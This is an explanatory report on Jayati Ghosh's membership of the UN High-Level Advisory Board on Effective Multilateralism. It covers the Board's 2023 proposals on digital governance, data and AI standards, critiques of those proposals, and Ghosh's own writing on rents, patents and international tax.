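# Jayati Ghosh, the UN Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism and the Global Governance of Digital Technologies

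## What was the Board, and what was Ghosh's part in it?

Jayati Ghosh, an Indian development economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was one of the twelve members of the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism (the Board). António Guterres set up this temporary panel in March 2022 to suggest better ways for countries to make decisions together. In April 2023 the Board published its proposals in *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (the 2023 report). It grouped them into six "shifts": trust in international institutions, the environment and energy, global finance, digital technology and data, peace and security, and emerging risks that cross borders. The proposals on artificial intelligence are in the sixth shift, alongside those on pandemics and organised crime.

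In debates about who should govern technology, "multilateral" describes decisions that states take among themselves, usually through an international organisation in which each has a seat. "Multi-stakeholder" arrangements also include companies, civil society and technical bodies. In its 2023 report the Board combined the two, keeping states at the centre but recommending formal status for cities and companies in certain negotiations. One of its models was the International Labour Organization, where governments share decisions with employers' and workers' organisations. In an endnote the Board conceded "real risks" in giving companies too much control, but said it still preferred careful inclusion to exclusion.

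### Ghosh's career

Ghosh taught economics at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi for nearly 35 years, according to the Indian news site The Wire, and chaired its Centre for Economic Studies and Planning. From 2002 to 2021 she was also executive secretary of International Development Economics Associates, a network of heterodox (non-mainstream) development economists. She sat on India's National Knowledge Commission from 2005 to 2009. The host of the Ralph Bunche Institute's podcast episode *Global inequality*, which interviewed her, said she had written or edited 20 books and written more than 200 scholarly articles. She has advised several UN agencies, and the health network Be-cause Health's profile *Jayati Ghosh* lists her as a member of a World Health Organization council on the economics of health and of an international commission for the reform of corporate taxation. The author's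 note to a column she wrote for Project Syndicate describes her as co-chair of the tax commission. Her career has centred on inequality, finance, tax and the position of poorer countries in the world economy rather than on computing or digital policy.

### Where the Board came from

In 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states pledged to strengthen global governance and asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, how to do it. He replied in September 2021 with a report, *Our Common Agenda*. It proposed a Summit of the Future, at which governments would discuss how to manage matters that no country can manage alone. The subjects were climate and sustainable development after 2030, the international financial system, peace, outer space, the digital space, major risks and the interests of future generations.

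Guterres announced the Board on 18 March 2022, as The Wire reported that day. Under its terms of reference, the Board's two main tasks were to identify the shared concerns on which governance most needed improving and to suggest improvements. It had to take account of existing institutions and laws, gaps, urgency, and fairness in global decision-making. Guterres also encouraged it to build on the proposals in *Our Common Agenda*, so the digital space was on its agenda before the members first met. The digital chapter is therefore not evidence that any particular member pressed for one.

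The United Nations described the Board's recommendations as "non-binding" in its announcement *Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism*, and said that they would inform member states' deliberations at the summit. The UN moved the summit from 2023 to September 2024, which gave governments well over a year to decide whether to take up the Board's ideas. David Passarelli, who headed the secretariat, told a meeting of UN agencies in March 2023 that the Board's 2023 report was one contribution among many (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-fifth session*, 2023). The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, in its reply to the Board's presentation, also called the proposals "at a minimum, a menu of options" and added that decisions at the UN ultimately rest with member states.

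Two other UN bodies have names so close to the Board's that readers easily mix them up:

- **The High-level Advisory Board on Economic and Social Affairs** works with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs and shares the abbreviation HLAB. Ghosh sat on this one too: the UN named her among its 20 members in January 2021, more than a year before the Board existed. It outlasted the Board, and the United Nations, on its page *HLAB*, reported a public dialogue that its members held in Addis Ababa in May 2026.
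- **The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence** came later. In October 2023, about six months after the Board had finished, Guterres told member states that he would appoint it "later this month", according to IISD (2023), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Its recommendations on AI are not the Board's.

### The twelve members

Guterres chose a former president and a former prime minister as co-chairs. The other ten members were officials, academics, campaigners and heads of institutes.

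| Member | Country | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen Johnson Sirleaf (co-chair) | Liberia | President from 2006 to 2018; winner of the Nobel Peace Prize |
| Stefan Löfven (co-chair) | Sweden | Prime minister from 2014 to 2021; former union leader |
| Xu Bu | China | President of the China Institute of International Studies; former ambassador |
| Poonam Ghimire | Nepal | Climate activist |
| Jayati Ghosh | India | Development economist |
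| Donald Kaberuka | Rwanda | Former finance minister and former president of the African Development Bank |
| Azza Karam | Egypt | Head of Religions for Peace; professor of religion and development |
| Nanjala Nyabola | Kenya | Writer and researcher on technology, media and society |
| Tharman Shanmugaratnam | Singapore | Senior minister; chair of several panels on global finance |
| Anne-Marie Slaughter | United States | Head of the think tank New America; former State Department official |
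| Ilona Szabó de Carvalho | Brazil | Founder of the Igarapé Institute, which works on human, digital and climate security |
| Danilo Türk | Slovenia | President from 2007 to 2012; former UN official |

Nine of the twelve members came from Africa, Asia or Latin America. Eight came from the Global South, if the term means the low- and middle-income countries of those regions and the Pacific, which excludes Singapore. That is an unusual balance for a body discussing digital rules, but the members did not speak for their governments. The UN presented them as "eminent persons", even though Tharman was a serving minister.

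Nyabola had the clearest background in technology. Her book *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* (2018) is about the internet and politics in Kenya, and when Guterres appointed her she was running Advox, a digital rights project of the media network Global Voices. Digital security was one of the three main concerns of Szabó's institute. Slaughter had written at length about networks as a way of organising international relations, not as a technical subject. Ghosh was one of several members, including Kaberuka and Tharman, who knew finance and development.

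### How the Board produced its text

The Centre for Policy Research at the United Nations University, a UN research institution, served as the Board's secretariat. Passarelli and Adam Day jointly led its work, which began in January 2022, two months before the public announcement. According to the university's project page, *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023), the Centre carried out the research, drafted the 2023 report and ran the logistics, in close cooperation with the Secretary-General's office.

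This is the best available evidence of who wrote the text, and it points to staff rather than members. It also qualifies the UN's frequent description of the Board as "independent". The members could recommend what they liked, but the people drafting for them worked inside the UN system. The Board thanked Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, among others, for "guidance and support". Those that gave money or help in kind included the foreign ministries of Sweden and Switzerland and several foundations.

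The members first met in person in New York on 27 and 28 April 2022. Afterwards, in the *First Public Statement of Co-Chairs of the High-Level Advisory Board*, Johnson Sirleaf and Löfven wrote that digital advances could serve humanity but could also "drive even greater inequality". The Board then invited proposals from the public and posted the main ones on its website. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, submitted a plan for UN reform. The co-chairs later wrote of meeting "hundreds of people" over the year and said that many of the recommendations had come out of these networks. Passarelli acknowledged that comments from UN agencies had also sharpened the text.

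The outline of the Board's report was fixed by February 2023, two months before publication. In *Six Transformational Shifts in Global Governance*, Johnson-Sirleaf and Löfven (2023) announced all six shifts and promised to "focus specifically on data governance", meaning the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, hold, move, use and profit from data. At the March meeting of UN agencies, Passarelli took the questions on digital platforms and data governance.

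Some members' work does appear in the finished text. The Board cited a paper from Szabó's Igarapé Institute when it proposed letting cities sign treaties. It also cited *Opening Up the Order*, an article that Slaughter wrote with Gordon LaForge in 2021, and made "networked", a word that recurs in Slaughter's earlier work, one of its ten principles of effective multilateralism. The citations are weak evidence of authorship, because a researcher on the secretariat could have added them unprompted, but they do show that the drafters knew of these members' ideas.

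### What the record shows of Ghosh's part

Little is recorded about Ghosh's own contribution. Her employer, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, announced her appointment in a short news item that repeated the UN's general description of the Board's task, with no mention of a particular subject assigned to her.

The co-chairs briefed the press at the launch on 18 April 2023 and handed a copy of the report to Csaba Kőrösi, the President of the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Noon Briefing Highlights* (2023). They are the only members quoted in the United Nations University's launch article, *A New Blueprint Calls for Reinvigorated Global Governance*. Nine days later the Board met member states in New York. The ambassadors of Germany and Namibia, who were steering preparations for the summit, wrote in the *Invitation to Member States to informal consultations* (2023)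 that Johnson Sirleaf and Löfven would introduce the report and that other members, whom they did not name, could join a more detailed session the next day.

Ghosh appears by name in the programme for a discussion in Geneva on 12 May 2023. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, announced in *How can finance and trade work for people and the planet?* (2023) that Day would give an overview of the 2023 report and that Ghosh would then brief the audience on its financial recommendations. These included new roles for the multilateral development banks, changes in the governance of the World Bank and better arrangements for countries in debt. The programme shows only what the organisers planned for a single event about finance and trade. Still, the United Nations University was one of the hosts, and it and its partners gave Ghosh the subject on which she had spent her career.

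The podcast interview for the Ralph Bunche Institute took place after Ghosh's appointment, and the host mentioned the Board when introducing her. She spoke as an economist about nutrition, how to measure inequality, and the conduct of vaccine companies during the Covid-19 pandemic, and did not present the Board's work.

Nothing in this record connects Ghosh with the drafting of the chapters on digital technology, data or AI. She may have commented on them or pressed for changes, since panels of this kind usually circulate drafts and she could well have had views on them, given her interest in patents and corporate power. But neither she nor the secretariat appears to have described any such contribution in public. PERI, her research institute at Amherst, introduces the work on its page for *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* as a task given to "Jayati Ghosh and 11 other members". That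 is accurate, but it could lead some readers to think she wrote the whole text.

As a member of the Board, Ghosh took part in a collective text, but her membership doesn't show that she wrote or would defend any given line. Only the co-chairs signed the preface, and no individual member signed a chapter. The proposals in the 2023 report are therefore the Board's, and can be attributed to Ghosh only where she has argued for them in her own articles, interviews or speeches.

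The difference appears even on the Board's central theme. Johnson Sirleaf and Löfven wrote in the preface that their starting point was "not one of disruption" and that they wanted to rebuild trust in a system with the UN at its core. In *Multilateralism in a Fragmented World*, a speech at the launch of a campaign for a new international economic order, Ghosh said that the existing structures of multilateralism are "simply not working" and called for rethinking the institutions. These views can be compatible, since someone may want to repair the system because it isn't working. But the speech, which unlike the preface is in Ghosh's own name, is much more impatient in tone.

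## What did the Board propose for digital technology, data and AI?

The Board asked governments for a new commission on digital matters, wider powers for international courts, a decade of work on data rules, a scheme for sharing data in emergencies and a timetable for common AI standards. In May 2023 it submitted the digital chapter separately, as *Shift Four* (2023), to UNCTAD's expert group on e-commerce and the digital economy, leaving out the pages on AI.

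### The diagnosis

The Board's main complaint was that countries and regions were each writing their own digital rules, and that these rules did not fit together. An endnote counted 137 of 194 countries with laws on data protection and privacy, which the Board treated as a sign of this wider fragmentation. The Board expected the differing rules to slow innovation and job creation, and to harm low-income countries and marginalised communities most. That is plausible, since a small exporter may struggle with rules that a multinational can pay lawyers to follow. But the only source the Board gave for this prediction was an IMF article on fragmentation in trade, debt and climate policy.

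The Board also thought that large companies had often introduced new technologies before governments had the staff or laws to manage them, and that the multilateral system was "even further behind". About 2.7 billion people were still offline. No single forum set the international agenda, and no body gathered evidence on digital harms as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does on global warming.

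On AI, the Board wrote that unregulated growth posed "massive – even existential – risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival. Many countries and regions had begun to write AI rules, but the Board found five faults in these efforts:

- Standards and approaches differed seriously between regions.
- Low- and middle-income countries had little meaningful involvement, which could widen the gap in technology.
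- Rules were developing slowly, and the international system was far behind the private sector.
- The same technology has civilian and military uses, and states or armed groups could misuse it.
- Officials often discussed development and climate action without considering what new technologies meant for peace and security.

These are faults in how governments and institutions work. The Board did not list among them the concentration of computing power, data and AI models in a few companies, although in the digital chapter it warned in general terms against letting a few capture the benefits of the digital age.

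### A commission on digitalisation

The largest new institution the Board proposed in the digital chapter was the Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization. The Board suggested four areas of work for it: human rights in the digital age, data governance, inclusive digitalisation (including internet access for everyone), and a "knowledge function". As part of the knowledge function, the Commission would publish regular assessments of digital development, define and measure digital harms, and set out options for dealing with them.

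The Board's two models were the UN Commission on the Status of Women, which has helped to write international standards since the 1940s, and the IPCC. Both have only states as members, although scientists write the IPCC's reports. The Board wanted a single deliberative forum that also included companies and civil society. This forum might absorb the work of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy. The Board thought that existing forums separated people with ideas from those with the power to act on them. For example, civil society groups could agree on a programme for digital rights but had no authority to carry it out.

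The Board left open who would make decisions in the new Commission. It asked governments to set up a task force through the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they were preparing for the Summit of the Future. The task force was to draft terms of reference and settle each group's decision-making role by the 2025 forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development. The Board insisted that it was focusing existing efforts, not adding an institution to "an already cluttered landscape". That would have been true only if older bodies had given up some of their work, and the Board did not name any that would have to.

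### Courts and digital harms

The Board also asked governments to consider widening the mandates of the International Criminal Court, the International Court of Justice and similar bodies so they could respond to digital threats to peace and security. Its examples included disinformation campaigns by states, interference with another country's digital infrastructure, and long internet shutdowns that violate human rights.

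This would be hard to do. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, and the International Criminal Court tries individuals, so neither could try a technology company. States would probably have to amend the courts' founding treaties. They would also need to agree on a definition of digital harm, which the new Commission was supposed to produce. The Board did not draft an amendment or say which acts should become crimes. It also made a more practical proposal, which was to train judges, especially in developing countries, using programmes like those that have prepared courts for environmental cases.

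In the fifth shift, on peace and security, the Board also wanted the summit to adopt a definition of collective security that recognised the risks of AI and cyberweapons. It proposed a "transparency platform" where scientists, security experts and arms-control bodies would pool information about technological risks and flows of weapons.

### Rules for data, and data for emergencies

The Board proposed an International Decade for Data. A group drawn from governments, companies and civil society would draft principles for a Global Data Compact, which states could adopt before the end of 2030. The separate Global Digital Compact was meant only to launch the Decade. The principles would strengthen people's and businesses' control over data about them, balance privacy against access, and improve data sharing between governments and the UN. The people whose data was at stake would help design the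 rules.

The Global Data Compact would not be legally binding. The Board modeled it on the UN's 2018 compact on migration, which gathers existing obligations and shared aims into one text, and said the data compact might "in time" become the blueprint for a treaty.

Stefaan Verhulst, a data-policy researcher at New York University, later suggested five priorities for the Decade in *Unlocking the Potential* (Verhulst 2023), a paper for the centre that had served as the Board's secretariat. The first was human rights. Others included training "data stewards", staff with the authority to arrange responsible sharing, and wider use of synthetic data, which imitates the patterns in real records without exposing anyone's details. Verhulst also wanted individuals and communities to have more say over how others reuse their data. The Board's 2023 report contains none of this detail.

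For emergencies, the Board proposed a data impact hub with a network of "data first responders". Suppose a flood forces thousands of people from their homes. A phone company's records could show relief agencies roughly where they have gone, but if the two sides start negotiating after the flood, the data may come too late. Under the Board's scheme, the company could voluntarily commit in advance to share certain data, with safeguards already approved and limits on what it handed over. Verhulst described how data holders and users would prepare such a commitment. They would agree on likely emergencies, work out what they needed, draft basic commitments, consult others and test the arrangement in a real case.

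In its final data proposal, which concerned the UN's own research, the Board asked governments to fund impartial research properly and to have the governing bodies of UN agencies, the World Bank and the IMF adopt an explicit policy of respecting it. It considered trustworthy public data one of the best defences against disinformation.

### AI standards and weapons

The Board asked the Summit of the Future to agree on a timeline for developing a "global architecture" for the design, development and use of AI, based on common standards. It did not propose an AI treaty or a regulator. The work could proceed through talks between governments, companies and civil society under the UN and the proposed Commission, with regular reports from a new scientific advisory board to the Secretary-General. The aim was to create shared definitions and standards for identifying and reducing global AI risks.

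The Board wanted to build on existing work, and pointed to the AI committee run by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, and to the recommendation on AI ethics that the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted in 2021. It added that the process "could" be linked to a fund for research and preparedness on existential risks from AI, but didn't specify an amount or a donor. An International Artificial Intelligence Agency is mentioned only in an endnote, which credits the suggestion to a student at a school in Singapore.

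The Board's proposals on weapons were more definite. Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, had stalled in the forum for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Board wanted the summit to set a deadline for that forum to produce draft rules, after which the General Assembly would take over. The move would matter because the convention's members decide by consensus, which lets a few governments hold up a text, while states can vote in the General Assembly. The Board also said governments should consider a global ban on nuclear launches outside human control.

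### An AI safety standard, step by step

To see how the AI proposals would fit together, suppose Ethiopia wants an international standard requiring developers to test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Amharic as in English.

Ethiopia could raise the matter in the UN-led talks, where it would sit alongside the companies that build the models and, perhaps, Ethiopian civil society groups. This is close to what the Board meant by inclusion in the first shift, where it wrote that effective multilateralism is "more than merely adding seats around a table". It wanted people outside national governments to have a real part in decisions, and it proposed a code of conduct for international negotiations that would commit governments to open data, independent science and the inclusion of smaller states. But Ethiopia would need expertise to make much use of its seat. The companies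 would bring engineers and their own test results, and the Board's AI recommendation provided no money to help poorer countries send specialists.

The Secretary-General's scientific advisory board would next report on how well current models handled different languages, and the Commission would use these findings in its own assessment. Ethiopia would have no guaranteed voice on the scientific board, since the 2023 report did not say how its members would be chosen. If the terms of reference gave Ethiopia a place in the Commission's assessment, it might have more influence there, because it could ask for measurements of how often safeguards failed in Amharic and other African languages. Those measurements might be Ethiopia's biggest gain, as few poorer countries could pay for such a study themselves. But the Commission could not force companies to hand over their data.

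The Board did not name a body that would then adopt the standard. If the General Assembly adopted it, Ethiopia would have the same vote as the United States or China, and poorer countries would have a majority if they voted together.

The Board's general views on voting would also help. It complained that consensus often means unanimity in practice, which lets a few states block action that most others want. It therefore recommended that the summit move some processes to a qualified majority, such as two-thirds of the votes, or a double majority, which requires a proposal to pass two separate counts. Its examples were environmental governance, disarmament and the international financial institutions, but not AI.

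Even a unanimous vote would not oblige a company in California or Beijing to run the Amharic test. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The test would become compulsory only when a government wrote it into law. Ethiopia could do so for its own market, but a developer might find it cheaper to leave that market than to comply. The countries where the companies are based or make most of their money would have the most power over them.

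The Board's technology proposals did much to include companies but very little to obligate them. It was tougher on companies elsewhere in its report. Under its first shift, in a recommendation headed "Include and obligate the private sector", it objected that a few large companies could influence international decisions without being held to account. In the environmental chapter it suggested protocols that would bind companies under existing treaties, and globally enforceable targets for industry. It also criticised trade and patent rules that allow private monopolies over clean technology, and proposed a licensing facility to help poorer countries get it. It proposed no equivalent for AI models, software or computing power.

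### The dispute over data flows and open forums

Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami mentioned the Board in a commentary for the online magazine Bot Populi in August 2024. Both work at IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy organisation that lists Bot Populi's articles among its own publications. IT for Change's *Full List of Publications* (2025) credits the piece to them. Chami is a deputy director there, according to the author's note in Bot Populi's *The imperatives of digital governance today*. The programme for the Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023) lists Gurumurthy as representing the Global Digital Justice Forum.

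Gurumurthy and Chami mainly criticized a late draft of the Global Digital Compact. They mentioned the Board once, as an example of a way of thinking about data that they believed would hurt the Global South. The disagreement is about interoperability, the ability of separate data systems, or separate sets of data rules, to work together. Gurumurthy and Chami accepted that computers need common formats to exchange data, but they objected to treating the rules in the same way. Data rules also determine who profits, which rights people have and which data a government may keep within its borders, and countries have good reasons to decide these matters differently.

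Their economic argument was that developing countries would let their data leave and then pay high prices for the products that foreign companies built with it. Access to data does not help much if a country lacks the skills and computers to use it. They wanted each government to be free to decide, sector by sector, when sending data abroad served its interests. Verhulst, who supported the Board's idea of a Decade for Data, likewise noted that developing countries often lack the means to collect and analyse data.

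Gurumurthy and Chami gave the example of genetic data. Public databases hold the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes, and anyone can use them, even anonymously. An international agreement, the Nagoya Protocol, recognises each country's right to control access to its genetic resources and share in the benefits. But once a sequence is in an open database, a drug company can use it to develop and patent a product, and the country of origin may never find out. This is a strong example of how open data can produce private gains, but a weaker argument against interoperability. The problem comes from unrestricted and anonymous access, and databases that share a format can still check who their users are.

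The Board's wording is a fair defence against part of this criticism, the charge that it wanted one set of rules for every country. In the passage that Gurumurthy and Chami paraphrased, the Board called for a system of data flows that "respects sovereignty and supports value creation everywhere", but they left those words out. The Board also wanted cooperation that "prioritizes convergence over uniformity", so that countries would agree on principles while keeping their own laws. A non-binding compact could hardly have imposed a single set of rules on anyone.

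The defence is much weaker on the question of who gains. The Board said that all countries should share in the benefits of data, but proposed no payment, tax or licensing rule to make this happen. It aimed to remove "all barriers" to using data for the public good, but did not say whether a law keeping health records inside a country would count as a barrier. The Board also drew on some sources that favour openness. It took its forecast that data flows would triple by 2026 from a World Economic Forum paper on "Data Free Flow with Trust", an approach to cross-border data that Gurumurthy and Chami specifically opposed. It described the principles behind its emergency hub as in keeping with that approach. Their criticism applies less to the hub itself, since it would allow only limited transfers under safeguards agreed in advance.

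Gurumurthy and Chami also criticized open multi-stakeholder forums, in a part of the commentary that does not mention the Board. They argued that bringing governments, companies and campaigners together does not produce decisions in the public interest, because powerful countries and large technology firms dominate the discussion. They cited a count of more than 21 such global initiatives since 2000, which shows how common these forums have become but does not by itself prove who controlled them. They proposed deciding, for each issue, who has a legitimate stake and how to settle conflicts between interests.

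The proposed Commission is open to this objection. The Board wanted the terms of reference to define each group's part in decisions, but it left the hardest question to a task force. Its own first shift contained a possible solution, because there it praised the International Labour Organization. Each country sends four delegates to that body, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, so companies cannot gain votes by sending more people. For the digital Commission's membership, however, the Board pointed in an endnote to the World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils. The Forum itself convenes these expert groups, which makes them an odd model for a Commission meant to stop a few interests from capturing the benefits of technology.

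IT for Change was still making the same case after the UN's 20-year review of the WSIS process in December 2025. In Bot Populi's *The road from WSIS to WSIS+20*, it called for binding rules on corporate power and a global public fund for basic digital capabilities. The Board had asked for new investment in public institutions, but its digital chapter contains neither such rules nor such a fund.

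## What has Ghosh herself said about who should make the rules?

Ghosh has written for years about who sets the world's economic rules, but she has said almost nothing about who should set the rules for AI. Her main subjects are patents, tax, international finance and pandemics. On all of them, she argues that rich countries and large companies have shaped the rules in their own favour, and that poorer countries need a bigger say in the decisions.

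### Artificial intelligence

Ghosh seems to have put her name to only two published remarks on AI, and neither is about regulation. She made one of them alone, in a November 2025 column that Nepali Times carried as *Can the developing world weather the next financial crisis*. She wrote that speculative money was pouring into AI shares, "driven more by hype than by proven returns". She listed this among several signs of a financial bubble and advised developing countries to protect themselves by managing capital flows and relying less on foreign debt. Her remark was a judgement about share prices, which someone could share while still expecting AI to change the world.

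The other remark is in a joint report on inequality by six experts, including Ghosh and led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. They delivered it in November 2025 to South Africa, which then held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to *Global panel proposed to combat elite wealth capture*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the committee thought digitalisation and AI could increase inequality within and between countries, even as they brought some benefits. This finding is about the effects of AI, and could support a UN treaty, national laws or a new tax. Ghosh does not appear to have said which of these she would prefer, or how many seats the Global South should have in any body that regulates AI.

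### Digital firms and intellectual property

Ghosh has a much fuller account of why some companies, including digital ones, earn so much. She calls the present system "rent-driven capitalism", where rent means income that a company gets from legal control of an asset, such as a patent, rather than from producing more. Pérez Caldentey and Torres, of the UN's economic commission for Latin America, interviewed her about the idea on 22 July 2025 for *Assumptions, history and rent*, an article in the commission's journal, CEPAL Review.

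The idea goes back to her 1983 doctoral thesis on land rent in north India. David Ricardo had explained rent by scarcity. Good land is limited, so as demand for food grows, farmers have to plant poorer fields, where each sack of grain costs more to produce. The price has to cover that higher cost, and the owners of the better fields keep the difference. Karl Marx described what he called absolute rent, which landlords can charge because they own the land and can keep others off it, even where land is not especially scarce. Ghosh concluded that the rents she had studied in India came mostly from landlords' control of the land.

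Control of this kind depends on the state. A landlord's claim has value because courts and police enforce it, and governments can create new kinds of property by passing laws. Ghosh gave financial claims, intellectual property and "cyberspace" as examples in her Heilbroner Lecture at the New School in New York on 29 April 2025, which Janata Weekly republished as *Power, Control, Inequality and Democracy in the Twenty-First Century*. Companies that grow rich from such property can then press for laws that extend it, and the extra income gives them more influence. Ghosh believes large multinationals increasingly make their money this way instead of by raising productivity, so the economy invests less and grows more slowly.

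Intellectual property fits the theory well because knowledge is not scarce in the way land is. Any number of factories can use the same formula at once unless a patent prevents it. Ghosh described such rights as "literally created out of thin air".

Suppose a company in a rich country holds the patent on a medical test, and 1,000 clinics in a poorer country each pay $500 a year to use it. Serving a clinic costs the company $50, and without the patent a rival would offer the test for about that price. The clinics pay $500,000 a year, of which $50,000 covers costs. The other $450,000 is rent in Ghosh's terms, and it leaves the poorer country because the law keeps rivals out. Over a patent's usual term of 20 years, that rent comes to $9 million.

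A defender of patents would ask what the company spent to invent the test. If the research cost $5 million, more than half of the $9 million only recovers that cost, and without a patent the company might never have started the research. This is the main economic case for patents, and it is strongest for drugs, which are expensive to develop and often cheap to copy.

Ghosh answered a broader version of this argument in the lecture, saying that high profits had not produced high investment. American companies' share of the profits of the world's 4,000 largest companies rose from about 50% in 2005–2009 to 77% in 2015–2019. Yet the United States invests about half as much of its national income as China, whose companies earn a far smaller share of those profits. She also quoted a study that linked rising concentration in American industries since 2000 with lower investment, higher prices and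 slower productivity growth.

The comparison with China proves little about patents. National investment includes roads and housing. The profit figures come from the consultancy McKinsey and measure "economic profit", which is profit after subtracting the cost of capital, so a Chinese company could earn large ordinary profits and add nothing to the total. They also end in 2019, before the surge in spending on AI data centres. The study of American industries is better evidence, but it is about concentration in general. Ghosh said that patents hold back later research too, but she gave no figures, and none of her evidence shows whether a particular drug or program would exist without a patent.

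Ghosh said she left digital technology and data out of the lecture's detailed examples because the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis and others had already discussed them well. Varoufakis argues that the owners of the big technology companies have become something like feudal lords. Ghosh thinks the problem is wider, because companies in many industries profit from favourable laws. McKinsey's figures support her view, since technology and media accounted for only about 39% of the growth in North American companies' economic profit. But she did name "Big Data" and the drug industry among the businesses with the highest excess profits, and said both depend heavily on private control over knowledge.

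Technology itself may explain why a few digital companies dominate. A messaging service becomes more useful as more people join, so the biggest one tends to keep growing regardless of patent law. Ghosh accepted that such effects are powerful in some industries but thought barriers created by governments were "possibly even more significant". Her argument is weakest for digital companies, because these effects are especially strong there and she did not review the evidence.

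Ghosh also thinks the owners of digital companies want to make rules themselves. In the lecture, she said that many of them seek new legal jurisdictions where companies would face fewer obstacles and workers would have fewer rights. In the CEPAL Review interview, she said that multinationals press governments to create special economic zones, often "bespoke", with different regulations from the rest of the country.

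In February 2026, Ghosh wrote a column, *Defend Taxpayers*, with Diego Llumá. Llumá runs communications for the Independent Commission for the Reform of International Corporate Taxation (ICRICT), which Ghosh co-chairs. They complained that Amazon and Walmart pay little or no tax in India because their local operations report losses, and criticised the Indian government for offering data centres a 20-year tax holiday. They argued that foreign investors who profit from India's digital economy should contribute to its upkeep, because Indian institutions and taxpayers built it. They also objected to a trade deal in which the United States made Indonesia abandon planned tariffs on data crossing its borders.

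Governments often defend low taxes as a way to attract investment. Ghosh and Llumá replied that investors care more about the size and growth of the market, infrastructure and workers' skills. That is a good answer for India, which has more than a billion potential customers, but a small country with few of these advantages might have more reason to fear that a company would go elsewhere.

### International institutions

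In *Globalization and the End of the Labor Aristocracy* (2017), Ghosh argued that imperialism had come to rely on an "international legal and regulatory architecture" that gives capital power over labour. One of her main examples is TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. In her account, the United States exported its strict patent rules to most of the world through TRIPS and later trade deals. In *Climate Imperialism in the Twenty-First Century*, Das, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2022) blamed the same global rules for "monopolies of knowledge" that any response to climate change would have to address.

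Her case for giving poorer countries more power is clearest on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. A country's votes at the IMF depend mostly on its quota, the share of the Fund's money it provides. Major reforms need 85% of the votes, and the United States has more than 15%, so it can block them on its own. Ghosh told Pérez Caldentey and Torres that most people involved know which reforms these institutions need, but the countries in control "will not allow it to happen". She expected other countries to set up their own systems for payments and trade credit, and thought the IMF and World Bank would become "essentially irrelevant" if they did not change.

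Ghosh wrote about pandemics with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who chaired the World Health Organization council on which Ghosh sat. Social Europe, an online magazine, summarised one of their joint columns as a call for a strategy "built on equitable and representative decision-making". The G20 committee explained why in its joint report, *G20 Extraordinary Committee of Independent Experts on Global Inequality* (2025), which says that during the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries' governments used patent rules and other means to secure most of the vaccines, and many people in poorer countries went without. Giving poorer countries more seats might have changed the rules on sharing vaccines, but it would not have built the factories to make them.

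Ghosh's most detailed arguments are about tax. Multinationals can shift profits between countries because tax law treats each subsidiary as a separate company. In the example of the medical test, the clinics could pay their fees to a subsidiary in a tax haven, and neither the poorer country nor the inventor's home country would collect much tax. Ghosh wants governments to treat a multinational as one business and divide its worldwide profit by measures such as sales and employees. If a company made $1 billion in profit worldwide, with 10% of its sales and 4% of its employees in Kenya, and the two measures counted equally, Kenya could tax $70 million.

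In *How to tax a multinational*, she proposed this for digital and traditional companies alike. She noted that the United States opposed special rules for digital companies, most of them American, because it would give up tax revenue for nothing in return. But ICRICT defended special taxes on digital services in a joint paper, *The US Threat to Progress on Tax Multilateralism*, as an efficient way to collect money from highly profitable technology companies. In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, Hebous and Klemm (2026) argued against a dedicated AI tax because people would ultimately bear the cost. They preferred taxes that capture digital-era rents without stifling innovation. This is fairly close to Ghosh's position on rents, although she has not proposed an AI tax or commented on their proposal.

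Ghosh also wants governments to negotiate tax rules through the UN's talks on a tax convention rather than through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In *Will Democracy Govern Capitalism — or Be Consumed by It?* (Social Europe, February 2026), she and Stiglitz called the UN "a forum less vulnerable to corporate capture". Talks led by the OECD produced a 15% global minimum tax on multinationals in 2021, but in January 2026 the more than 145 countries involved agreed to exempt large American companies. Stiglitz and Ghosh wrote that the leaders of the G7, seven rich democracies, had settled the terms beforehand under threat of American retaliation, and that the other countries then "rubber-stamped" them.

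The OECD talks on the minimum tax took a decade, and the result began to break down within five years. That weakens the objection that universal forums are slow because so many governments with different interests have to agree. But more than 145 countries had seats in the OECD talks too, and this did not give poorer countries much power when the G7 could decide the terms in advance. Stiglitz and Ghosh did not explain in the column why the UN would be better protected against this. One advantage of the UN is that poorer countries have a majority in the General Assembly, which is due to vote on the convention in 2027.

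A majority cannot make the United States join, however, and the country has already left the talks. Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026) reported in August that dozens of other governments were still negotiating. African countries had proposed letting governments also tax companies where payments and market engagement take place, which could cover social media advertising and digital subscriptions. Governments could collect such taxes in their own markets without American consent, but they might face retaliation.

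Ghosh has lost patience with large international panels. Speaking of her time on several boards, including the one on effective multilateralism, she told Pérez Caldentey and Torres that members spend their energy arguing over wording and trying to add "more progressive elements", and then the document "disappears into cyberspace". This suggests that members did debate drafts, although she did not say which board or passages she meant. She was now more interested in small groups of countries that agree to act together. Her examples included a plan by Brazil, South Africa, Spain and Chile to tax the extremely wealthy, and debtor countries sharing the terms their creditors had offered.

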